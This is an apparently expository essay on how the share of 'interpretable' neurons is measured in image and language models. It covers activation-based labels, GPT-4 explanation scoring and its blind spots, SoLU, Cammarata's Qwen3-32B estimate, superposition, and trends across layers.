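Much of the work on language models, like the precision measure, relies on the inputs that activate a neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily this evidence misleads. They used BERT, an early language model, to turn each of 624,712 sentences into a list of 768 numbers. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

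Among the Quora questions, the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they were about people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one collection would have found a clear and convincing label for the neuron, but the label would have depended on the collection. Across the four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

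As a control, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or a random draw. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from single neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions (which mix all 768 numbers), and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the top ten come from a different cluster in each collection. The annotators contributed too, since some saw patterns far more readily than others.

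The "neurons" in this experiment are entries in BERT's output vector, which corresponds to the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Godfrey and colleagues' argument about rotations gives little reason to expect these axes to be special, so MLP neurons could still be better than random directions despite the near tie between 80% and 82%. The experiment does show that a shared theme in ten top examples is weak evidence for a label, especially when all ten come from one kind of text.

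### Testing descriptions for misses and false alarms

In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of about 300,000 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of ten text excerpts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

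Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Only about 0.6% of the neurons had scores that high. For each description, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether those fit the description.

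The neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions. Of the strings that activated them, only 50% fit. One neuron, which GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. (Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall, because they treat the description as a prediction about the neuron. Gale and colleagues treat the neuron as a prediction about the picture, which swaps the terms.)

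A score of 0.8 can coexist with so many errors because ten excerpts give most errors no chance to appear. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and a description that says "2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong. The scoring will reveal this only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If *p* is the share of excerpts that do, the chance is

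1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

With "2001" in one excerpt out of a thousand, the error goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

The test may make the descriptions look worse than they are. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a very weak response to an unrelated word counted as much as a strong one. Some descriptions were also too vague to test cleanly. More than 30% of those in OpenAI's collection contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. Explainer models better than the 2023 version of GPT-4 might also write more accurate descriptions. The scoring method would still be flawed, because it would pass a bad description from a newer model just as easily.

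### Scores that survive a wrong label

The sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues show which mistake each measure overlooks. When they added false labels to a correct concept, the share of top inputs that show the concept, which Gale and colleagues call precision, did not fall for any neuron. This supports the earlier point about labels that are too broad. The correlation score detected the added labels for 99.9% of neurons on an unbiased sample of inputs, but for only 60% on a sample that was half top examples and half random ones, as in OpenAI's method.

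Informedness has the opposite weakness, since it can stay high when a label is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to exactly the 1,000 cats in a collection of 100,000 pictures, and someone labels it "black cat", although only half the cats are black. Every black cat activates the neuron, so the hit rate is 100%. The other 500 cats count as false alarms, but they are only 0.5% of the remaining pictures, so informedness is still 0.995. In experiments by Oikarinen and colleagues, inverse balanced accuracy, which appears to be informedness on another scale, detected the deletion of half the correct labels for only 64% of neurons. The difference between mean activations with and without the concept, which is the numerator of the selectivity index, detected it for 60%.

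Most of these failures occur with rare concepts. When a concept is present in more than about a tenth of inputs, nearly every measure detects added labels. Many neurons respond far less often than that, and most of what a safety team would want to find is also far rarer.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic problem with OpenAI's scores. The published files list each neuron's five top excerpts before the random ones. Chen tested a rule that ignores the description and predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts. Over 400 neurons, the rule reached an average correlation of 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4 using the description. Chen devised the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 could not have used it because it did not see the order of the excerpts. The result still shows that much of the score depends on separating active excerpts from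 inactive ones, which takes much less understanding than predicting the tokens on which a neuron fires.

Sparse-autoencoder features have a similar problem. One common test shows a language model short passages with some tokens marked and asks whether the marked tokens fit the feature's description. For 500 features of GPT-2 Small, Chen found that answering "yes" whenever the middle token carried a mark gave a balanced accuracy of 97.9%. The language models that read the descriptions managed 83.8%. The rule works because the software had centred almost all the positive examples on the feature's strongest activation. (The stored data did not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code.)

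In Chen's study, one scoring model ranked 49 features similarly on the centred passages and on text cut at random points, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen therefore did not find that such cues put features in the wrong order, but the model's average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331. Part of that fall may come from other differences between the two sets of text, such as their length. A shift like this might not change which of two features scores higher, but it would change how many features score above 0.4.

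Scores also depend on the choice of text and examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the body of text, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of those explanations. These choices affected the scores of sparse-autoencoder features more than the differences between autoencoders did, even though the scores are meant to measure those differences.

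*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models and used standard methods to score descriptions of the resulting features. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the scores were similar to those for the trained models. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to describe accurately. A description can therefore score well even when the feature it describes is trivial. The result may not apply to neurons, because the study scored sparse autoencoder features.

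### What this does to totals

The share of units counted as highly selective depends heavily on which error the measure leaves out. Gale and colleagues applied three measures to the same units in AlexNet's fc7 layer, using the same photographs. A selectivity index was above 0.9 for 66% of the units, precision was above 0.9 for 0.6%, and no unit met the test for localist selectivity. Some of the 66% respond to several classes about equally, and some of the 0.6% miss most of their class.

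Two measures can also show opposite trends. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on small photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalisation. The units in the networks with batch normalisation had a much lower selectivity index but higher mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the image's class. The two results are compatible because, as Morcos and colleagues point out, a unit that carries a little information about every class has a low index. But someone who saw only the index would conclude that batch normalisation had made the units less informative.

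The same difficulty arises when researchers count the neurons in a language model that are specific to one language. A common method, LAPE, measures how often each neuron's activation exceeds a threshold in each language, and looks for neurons whose rates are uneven. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares whole distributions of activations, and finds language-specific neurons that LAPE misses. Some have positive activations for every language but behave differently for one of them. Others have negative activations for one language and positive activations for the rest, so their rates are still nearly even.

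A count of selective units, like a count of labels, also needs a baseline. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that finding selective neurons is weak evidence that selectivity matters unless one knows how many to expect by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions provided such a baseline and did about as well as the single neurons.

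## The share of language-model neurons with a clear meaning

In 2023, a team at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL by the most generous of its measures. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, put the share at about 90% for Qwen3-32B. The models, the tools and the definition of a clear neuron all changed in between. The rise is evidence about neural networks if better models or tools caused it, but not if a looser definition did.

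### Explain, simulate, score

The 1.7% comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). Huang and colleagues later tested its descriptions for misses and false alarms. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to simulate the neuron's activations. The score was the correlation between the simulated and real activations. According to the research group EleutherAI, GPT-4 wrote each description from a list with one token per line, each followed by a tab and the neuron's activation.

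A correlation of *r* means that the predictions account for *r*² of the variance in the neuron's activation. According to the blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons (1.7%) had descriptions that captured more than half of the variance, which requires a correlation above 0.71. Cammarata quotes the same percentage.

A low score has several possible causes. The neuron may respond to a mix of unrelated things, GPT-4 may have missed a real pattern when writing the description, or it may have misapplied a good description when predicting. Even a neuron that responds mainly to one pattern can score low. Suppose a neuron is active on 2% of tokens, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 10. A description that identifies all of those tokens but not their strengths accounts for 75% of the variance. If related patterns make up half of the active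 tokens and the description covers only the main one, the figure drops to 37%, which is below the threshold.

When OpenAI announced the work, it acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. OpenAI also reported that scores rose when GPT-4 thought up counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing how the neuron responded to them, when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when researchers trained the model under study with a different activation function, the function each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Only the new activation function changes the neurons themselves, so it was already clear in 2023 that a low share reflected the tools as well as the model.

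### Human judges and the SoLU experiment

A year earlier, people looking at ordinary language models had found far more readable neurons. Anthropic researchers wanted to know whether a new activation function would make neurons easier to interpret. They called it SoLU, for softmax linear unit. If *xᵢ* is the sum that arrives at neuron *i*, its output is

SoLU(*x*)*ᵢ* = *xᵢ* · exp(*xᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*xⱼ*)

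where the sum at the bottom runs over all the neurons in the layer. The function makes the neurons compete. Four neurons with sums of 4, 1, 1 and 1 output about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so a lead of four to one becomes a lead of eighty to one. This penalises a network for spreading a concept over many neurons at similar strength.

For each of 600 neurons, some of the researchers read about 20 snippets of text in which the neuron fired heavily and judged whether they could quickly find a clear hypothesis for its meaning. The sample had 300 neurons from ordinary models and 300 from SoLU models, in five sizes from one layer to 64. The neurons appeared in random order, and the judges did not know which kind of model each came from. They found a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons from ordinary models and 60% of those from SoLU models. With samples this large, a gap of 25 percentage points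 is unlikely to be due to chance.

With SoLU alone, however, a model performed only as well as an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. An extra normalisation step, which rescales the layer's outputs, recovered the lost performance and kept the neurons readable. But the researchers suspected that rescaling also allowed some superposition to return. When no neuron in the layer fires strongly, the step magnifies the weak activations, so a concept spread across many of them can still affect the rest of the model, and someone who reads only the strong firings would miss it. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to find and others harder to find.

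*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found neurons much harder to interpret. It studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. A human rater scored neurons on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

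A median score of 0 means only that at least half of the neurons scored 0, so 35% could still have a clear meaning. The rater also had to make sense of both weak and strong activations, which is harder than finding a theme in 20 snippets that strongly activate a neuron.

The gap between 35% and 1.7% is more revealing, because both figures describe ordinary language models of roughly the same generation. The twentyfold difference seems to arise mainly because it is much easier for a person to quickly form a hypothesis about a neuron than to write a description that predicts half of the variance. The models were not identical, so the comparison is rough. Still, much of the gap between 1.7% and 90% already existed in 2022 and 2023, before anyone had built the newer models.

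### Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B

Cammarata reports that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata describes the audits behind these numbers as preliminary, and reports similar results for much larger models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

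Counting poles is itself a change from 2023. In Qwen3 and most other current models, a neuron computes two sums, a gate *g* and a second number *u*, and its activation is

*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

SiLU is close to zero when *g* is very negative and close to *g* when *g* is large. A strongly positive *g* therefore lets the neuron activate, and the sign of *u* determines whether the activation is positive or negative. With *g* = 3, the activation is about +5.7 if *u* is 2 and −5.7 if *u* is −2. GPT-2's neurons have only one sum, and their activation function almost never gives an output much below zero, so in practice each has one pole.

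A neuron in Qwen3-32B might respond to French verbs with positive activations and to chess with negative ones. Cammarata's count would record two clear poles, while a count of whole neurons would record one neuron with two unrelated meanings. If every neuron has two poles in the count, a 90% share of clear poles means that both poles are clear in 80% to 90% of neurons, depending on how often unclear poles occur in the same neuron. Separating the signs is reasonable because later layers can distinguish them, but it raises the share counted as clear.

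Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends heavily on other choices, especially how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. According to Cammarata, including such responses tends to add related topics more than it makes readable neurons unreadable, but it does change how many neurons have a single job. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This equals the 90% with one job plus the 7% with two related jobs, though the samples differ.

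The threshold can also keep either a fixed percentage of each neuron's activations or everything above some fraction of its maximum. A neuron that fires at nearly full strength on thousands of different words would look very different under these two rules. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to all neurons, because some naturally fire more often than others. That caution is sensible when studying a single neuron, but the share of neurons with a clear meaning is hard to interpret if the test varies from one neuron to the next.

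Auditors may also disagree about what counts as "one thing". Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which one auditor might count as a single function and another as two. He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which what a neuron detects expands in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

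This history is plausible, and it would make an odd-looking neuron much less mysterious. But it also makes "related" a very loose term, because enough small steps can connect almost any two topics. The claim needs a control, such as pairing jobs at random from different neurons and measuring how often the same auditor finds a connection. A verdict of "related" would mean little if the auditor linked half of these random pairs, but Cammarata's 7% would be impressive if the auditor linked one in fifty.

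Cammarata puts little weight on the single score. He says he included it because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number, and that it is meant to give only a rough idea of the kind of network. He cares more about why different things share a neuron.

### Sorting by circuit instead of by topic

Tigges and colleagues tried to make judging whether a neuron has "one job" depend less on an auditor's sense of what belongs together. In their companion study to Cammarata's essay, they traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output, then grouped firings with similar connections. Each group, called a mode, is one computational role of the neuron. Two topics that look unrelated can fall into the same mode if the network handles them the same way.

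Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that matters far more than the others for the network's output. This supports Cammarata's general picture but doesn't confirm the figure of 90%, because "most" is a weaker claim, modes are not the same as jobs, and the model is different. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and uses a component called a router to send each token to only a few of them.

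Routing may make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert that mostly receives computer code will contain neurons that fire mostly on code, even if those neurons respond to everything they receive. inneratom-ai found signs of this in two other mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them, and sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much less on what the token is, so the effect there may be smaller. Routing cannot explain the 90% figure, because Qwen3-32B has no router.

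Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions capture what neurons do. They had language models that can run their own experiments (research agents) write a description of each neuron, then gave the descriptions to other models to use in several tasks.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and decided whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is a good result, but random text makes the test easy. For example, Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado. A judge given the broader description "American states" would also do well, because few random passages mention any state. Including passages about other states, such as Utah, would make the test harder.

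The Colorado neuron also activates, though rarely, on text about tornadoes, and detection is weak at catching descriptions that omit a rare trigger like this. If half of the test passages activate the neuron and 2% of those are about tornadoes, leaving tornadoes out of the description makes the judge misclassify at most 1% of all the test passages. That is well below the 5% it misclassifies with the average description.

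The simulation test is closer to what OpenAI did in 2023. A model uses the description to predict the activation on each token, but the score depends on how much the predictions help the network. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which makes the network's own predictions worse, and then put the simulated activations in place of the real ones:

recovery = damage repaired by the simulated activations / damage that is repairable at best

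For text where the neuron fires strongly, recovery was 73%. This is a percentage of the damage that could be repaired, so the share of the total damage can be lower. If switching a neuron off did 10 units of damage and 8 were repairable, a recovery of 73% would mean repairing about 5.8 units, or about 58% of the total.

This score falls only for errors that affect the network, whereas a correlation falls for every error, according to its size. That makes the newer score better for understanding what the network does. But 73% and the 2023 correlations are on different scales, so neither can be read as an improvement on the other.

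Finally, models used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. I doubt a badly mistaken description could produce such text, but an incomplete one could. For example, text about Colorado might activate the Colorado neuron more strongly than anything in the collection without showing whether it also responds to tornadoes.

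### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap study what a neuron contributes when it fires, rather than what makes it fire. Many different situations can make a neuron fire, but its contribution can only point along its fixed vector *v* or in the opposite direction, −*v*.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same neuron, as with their "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what activates it, because a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel are unrelated. But its output has one function, which is to make the token "John" more likely. (Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it does this by adding −*v*.) An auditor who listed only the topics would record two unrelated functions. The tool behind Cammarata's estimate had the same problem when it didn't take into account that the next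 word was "boat".

Both answers are needed to describe the neuron. "Adds John" describes its effect well but is a poor guide to when it will fire, since a model presumably has other ways of producing such a common name. "Password tools and Gospels" is a good guide to when it will fire but describes its effect poorly.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find out what a vector promotes. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a calculation's output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get a single rule for translating a vector in the middle of the network into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy values, which corrupt the average. Their improved version mostly discards the groups of positions that give poor readings,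 and also filters out spurious words.

With the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This would happen if, for example, a single contribution made both "John" and "bread" more likely. The John neuron doesn't do this, even though it fires on unrelated topics.

This does not mean that 99% of neurons have a clear meaning. A neuron whose vector promotes nothing recognisable also does not add two unrelated concepts. The percentage is also of cases rather than neurons, so a mixed neuron that seldom fires may seldom be counted. Noise in the lens is less of a concern here, because stray words would usually make a clean vector look mixed and so raise the share of mixed cases, though a poor reading could also hide a weak second concept.

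### Comparing the three figures

| Figure | Unit counted | Activation range | Judge | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (Bills and colleagues) | Whole neurons in GPT-2 XL | All tokens in strongly activating and random passages | GPT-4's predictions, scored by correlation | Does a short description account for over half of the variance? |
| 90% (Cammarata) | Poles in Qwen3-32B | Depends on a chosen threshold for weak activations | Preliminary audits with an automated tool | Does the pole have one main job? |
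| 1% or less (Shone and Dunlap) | Sampled cases of a neuron's contribution | Strength changes the size of the push, and only the sign changes its direction | Concepts read from the output vector with the J-lens | Does the neuron add two unrelated concepts at once? |

The 1.7% and 90% results differ in every column of the table, so the rise between them doesn't measure how much neurons improved. The 90% and 1% figures are compatible even though 10% of poles don't clearly have one main job, because a pole can respond to two topics and still add one concept, as the John neuron does. If all of Cammarata's doubtful poles were like that, Shone and Dunlap's figure could be zero.

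Comparisons within one study are much more reliable. In the SoLU experiment, the same judges answered the same question to produce the 35% and 60% figures, so the difference reflects the models. Cammarata's comparison of Qwen3-32B with larger models would be valid for the same reason if the thresholds stayed the same.

The definition probably accounts for a large part of the 88-point rise. The share that judges gave ordinary models in 2022 was 33 points higher than the following year's 1.7%, and Cammarata's count is even more lenient in two ways, since it treats the signs separately and allows related offshoots.

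Better tools must account for some of it too. OpenAI found in 2023 that stronger models wrote better descriptions, and today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 was. They are also cheap enough to use more freely. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 by earlier methods. An agent that can test a guess and revise it also has an advantage over a model that makes a single guess from a fixed list of passages.

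It is hardest to estimate how much of the difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B comes from the models themselves. SoLU shows that changing the activation function can raise the share of readable neurons by 25 points with the same judges, and Cammarata reports that ordinary architectural improvements made the last layer of an image network readable, but neither result compares these two models. That would require running the 2026 audit on GPT-2 XL and the 2023 scoring on Qwen3-32B. If the audit found that 85% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were readable, the earlier result was due to the old tools or the old standard, whereas a figure of 20% would mean that the models themselves differ. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim, which would at least show whether a different team gets a similar number.

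### The case for superposition

The 90% figure is compatible with superposition, although Cammarata treats it as evidence against the theory. In Elhage and colleagues' small artificial networks, many neurons had secondary features that showed up only in weaker activations, so an audit that concentrates on strong activations would judge those neurons to have one clear meaning. Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd, and their descriptions work best there. Superposition predicts that the activations between those percentiles are harder to interpret.

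The SoLU experiment also fits the theory well, because it suggests that superposition is useful to a network. Suppressing superposition made the models perform as if they were at least a third smaller, and their performance recovered once weak activations could pass through again.

Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on their model's 512 neurons and obtained 4,096 features. They argue that the typical feature is interpretable, and they examined several that have specific effects on the output but do not correspond to any neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only *k* neurons at a time. If a probe can detect a concept from one neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to the concept, but if the probe does much better with several, the concept is probably spread across them. They concluded that early layers represent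 many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers seem to have some dedicated neurons. A list of single-neuron labels would therefore miss the features represented by combinations, even if every label were accurate.

However, polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they once seemed, because training can favour them even where superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the next token perfectly after A but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (a measure of prediction error) is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈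 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though one neuron can't store anything in superposition. When Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic.

Cammarata objects to the original example. *Zoom In* described a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, and took this to mean that the network had stored "car" as a combination for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the required structure. Linsefors adds evidence from language models. A method that breaks a network's weights into separate working parts found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas superposition would predict more. She limits her claim to well-trained networks that are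 close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity does not need to compress anything.

These objections count more against the idea that networks randomly pack unrelated concepts into a neuron's strong firings than against the idea that weak activations carry extra concepts jointly. Tigges and colleagues found that deleting most weak activations harms the model only modestly, which is evidence against a large hidden store of important concepts. But that result is an average over ordinary text, so it could miss a concept that the model rarely needs. Researchers can test the disagreement by checking whether later neurons respond to particular combinations of weakly active neurons, and whether the model's answers change when those combinations are broken up. They can't resolve it with the percentage of readable poles, because that percentage is calculated by scoring each pole separately.

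## How the counts change from layer to layer

The 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B covers all 64 layers, and Cammarata notes that the share varies with depth. An average of 90% could mean that every layer is close to 90%, or that 58 layers are at 95% and the other six at about 42%. Anyone planning to monitor a particular layer would therefore want the figure for that layer as well as the average.

Finding neurons for a concept in layer 20 does not establish that layer 20 is the right place to monitor that concept or edit it out. Layer-by-layer trends depend heavily on the labelling tool and the design of the network, and in a direct test, locating a fact was almost no help in choosing where to edit it.

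### Colours first, objects later

Bau and colleagues found that in AlexNet, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers (conv1 and conv2), while more detectors for objects and their parts appeared in the last (conv5). This held whether the network had learned to recognise scenes or objects, though training on scenes produced more of the high-level detectors.

Some of this change is unavoidable. A unit in conv1 takes input from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, which is too small to show a recognisable dog, and each later layer draws on a wider area. A wider area makes object detectors possible but doesn't guarantee them, because the counts in a layer at a fixed depth also depend on training. When AlexNet was trained without human labels, conv5 had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. Training without dropout, which randomly switches units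 off during training, also gave conv5 more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

The trend also depends on whether people or the program label the units. People described one conv4 unit as a detector of windows, while the program matched it to the texture "chequered". For another unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the program chose "crosswalk". The program's labels move the first unit from objects to textures and the second out of simple patterns, so a chart of concept types by layer would look different if people had labelled every unit.

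### How much of the trend comes from the tool

The crowdworker test described earlier covered all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each layer, Bau and colleagues give the number of units for which people had found a valid description. For those units only, they then give the share of labels that raters accepted:

| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
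|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

From conv1 to conv5, acceptance of the automatic labels rises by 34 percentage points, but acceptance of the human labels rises by only 9. Most of the apparent improvement with depth therefore comes from the program getting better at describing the units. This happens between conv1 and conv2, where the gap between human and automatic labels falls from 45 points to 20. The gap is also 20 points in conv5, because both kinds of label gain 15 points between conv2 and conv5.

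Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to their list of concepts, because its colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units. The first layer of an image network reliably contains detectors for edges at particular angles and for contrasts between two colours. The list includes striped textures but has no term for a single edge tilted at 45 degrees.

The tool does not account for the whole trend, which also appears with human labels, though much more weakly. The share of all units in a layer that have both a valid human description and an accepted label rises from 22% in conv1 to 54% in conv5 with automatic labels, and from 49% to 69% with human labels. Even this smaller rise may partly reflect the raters, since Bau and colleagues suspect that people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects than on the shapes and textures of the early layers.

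### The last layer of InceptionV1

InceptionV1 seemed to show the opposite trend. Its early layers were fairly easy to understand, but when Cammarata and others first studied its last layer, they found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret.

GoogLeNet is another name for the same architecture. Bau and colleagues ranked it above AlexNet for the number of distinct concepts detected in the last convolutional layer. The two groups applied different standards, since *Network Dissection* also counts units that a person would call mixtures. For example, it shows GoogLeNet units that respond to horses and dogs, or to white ellipsoids and jets, and describes them as generalising a concept.

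In 2026, Cammarata reported training versions of InceptionV1 with the kind of architectural improvements that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. The model size and training data stayed the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were now easy to interpret, and the network was broadly legible throughout. Depth itself therefore does not make neurons unreadable, since these neurons were still in the last layer. Cammarata's explanation is that problems in the original architecture made its later layers "overflow".

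Better tools could explain part of the rise, since Cammarata also blames weak tools for making the late layers look incoherent. But when Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers still looked messy, so the new tools alone don't make every network look clean. This is only a partial control, and a blind comparison of neurons from the two versions, as in the SoLU experiment, would be a fuller test.

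A high share of interpretable neurons can also hide a change in what the neurons detect. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible, but neurons in the smaller ones detected broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had neurons for many specific kinds. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes a more extreme version of this experiment. Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1, called 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable, and one neuron for curves and rings had replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. A layer with 480 narrow detectors and a layer with ten broad ones can therefore both score 100%. The difference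 matters to a safety reviewer because a neuron for chemistry in general can't distinguish a question about nerve agents from a homework question.

高 also reports that over 99% of the neurons in ConvNeXt's last layer were readable with Cammarata's visualisation methods. This need not conflict with the low share that Godfrey and colleagues found in ConvNeXt, because they looked at a point where no function acts on each unit separately. Anyone comparing ConvNeXt's interpretability across the two studies would be comparing different neurons as well as different tests.

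### Scores by layer in language models

In GPT-2 XL, the automated descriptions scored lower in deeper layers, according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university course notes. OpenAI reported that its method worked poorly for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". In layer 10 of 48, the average score on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages was 0.147, a correlation that accounts for about 2% of the variance.

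OpenAI's team also searched layer 10 for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that would be easier to describe. It wrote a description of a random direction, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of single neurons. The layer therefore contains directions that a sentence can describe fairly well, but the search selected them for being easy to describe, so they may not be the ones the model uses.

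The fall with depth may come largely from the scoring task. In the first layers, attention has brought in little information from earlier tokens, so a neuron's activation depends mostly on the current token. A description such as "the word Paris" can predict that activation well. A neuron in a later layer might respond to the third item in a list, or to a character who is lying. Even a correct description of such a neuron is harder to apply token by token.

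A second method, SASC, also scored worse in the later layers of BERT. According to Atkinson and Feucht, SASC writes a description of a unit from short strings of words that activate it strongly, then checks whether new text written to fit the description also activates it. The units in that test were learned features rather than neurons, and short strings leave out context that a late feature may depend on.

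Early layers look much less interpretable under other methods. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the probing study from the previous section, found that many features in these layers are spread over several neurons. So early neurons are the easiest to describe by OpenAI's method, but among the least likely to represent a concept alone by the probing study's. Both results can hold because OpenAI started with a neuron and looked for words to describe it, whereas the probing study started with a concept and looked for neurons that detect it. For example, a neuron may respond predictably to a few word fragments while the model needs five such neurons to recognise a two-word phrase.

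### Neurons that never fire

Some neurons cannot be labelled because they do not activate on any text in the sample. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) calls these dead neurons, and they were common in the early layers of the older models it studied. The share of a layer's neurons that have a clear meaning depends on whether dead neurons are counted. If 600 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are dead and 360 of the other 400 have a clear meaning, the share is 90% of active neurons but 36% of all neurons.

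Whether a neuron counts as "dead" also depends on the sample of text. If a neuron stays silent on *n* independent tokens, then with 95% confidence it fires on less than about 3/*n* of tokens. For 20 million tokens, that is less than one in 6.7 million. In a widely used model that processes a billion tokens a day, such a neuron could still fire up to 150 times a day. It may be useless, or it may respond only to a rare trigger, and a count of silent neurons does not distinguish between the two.

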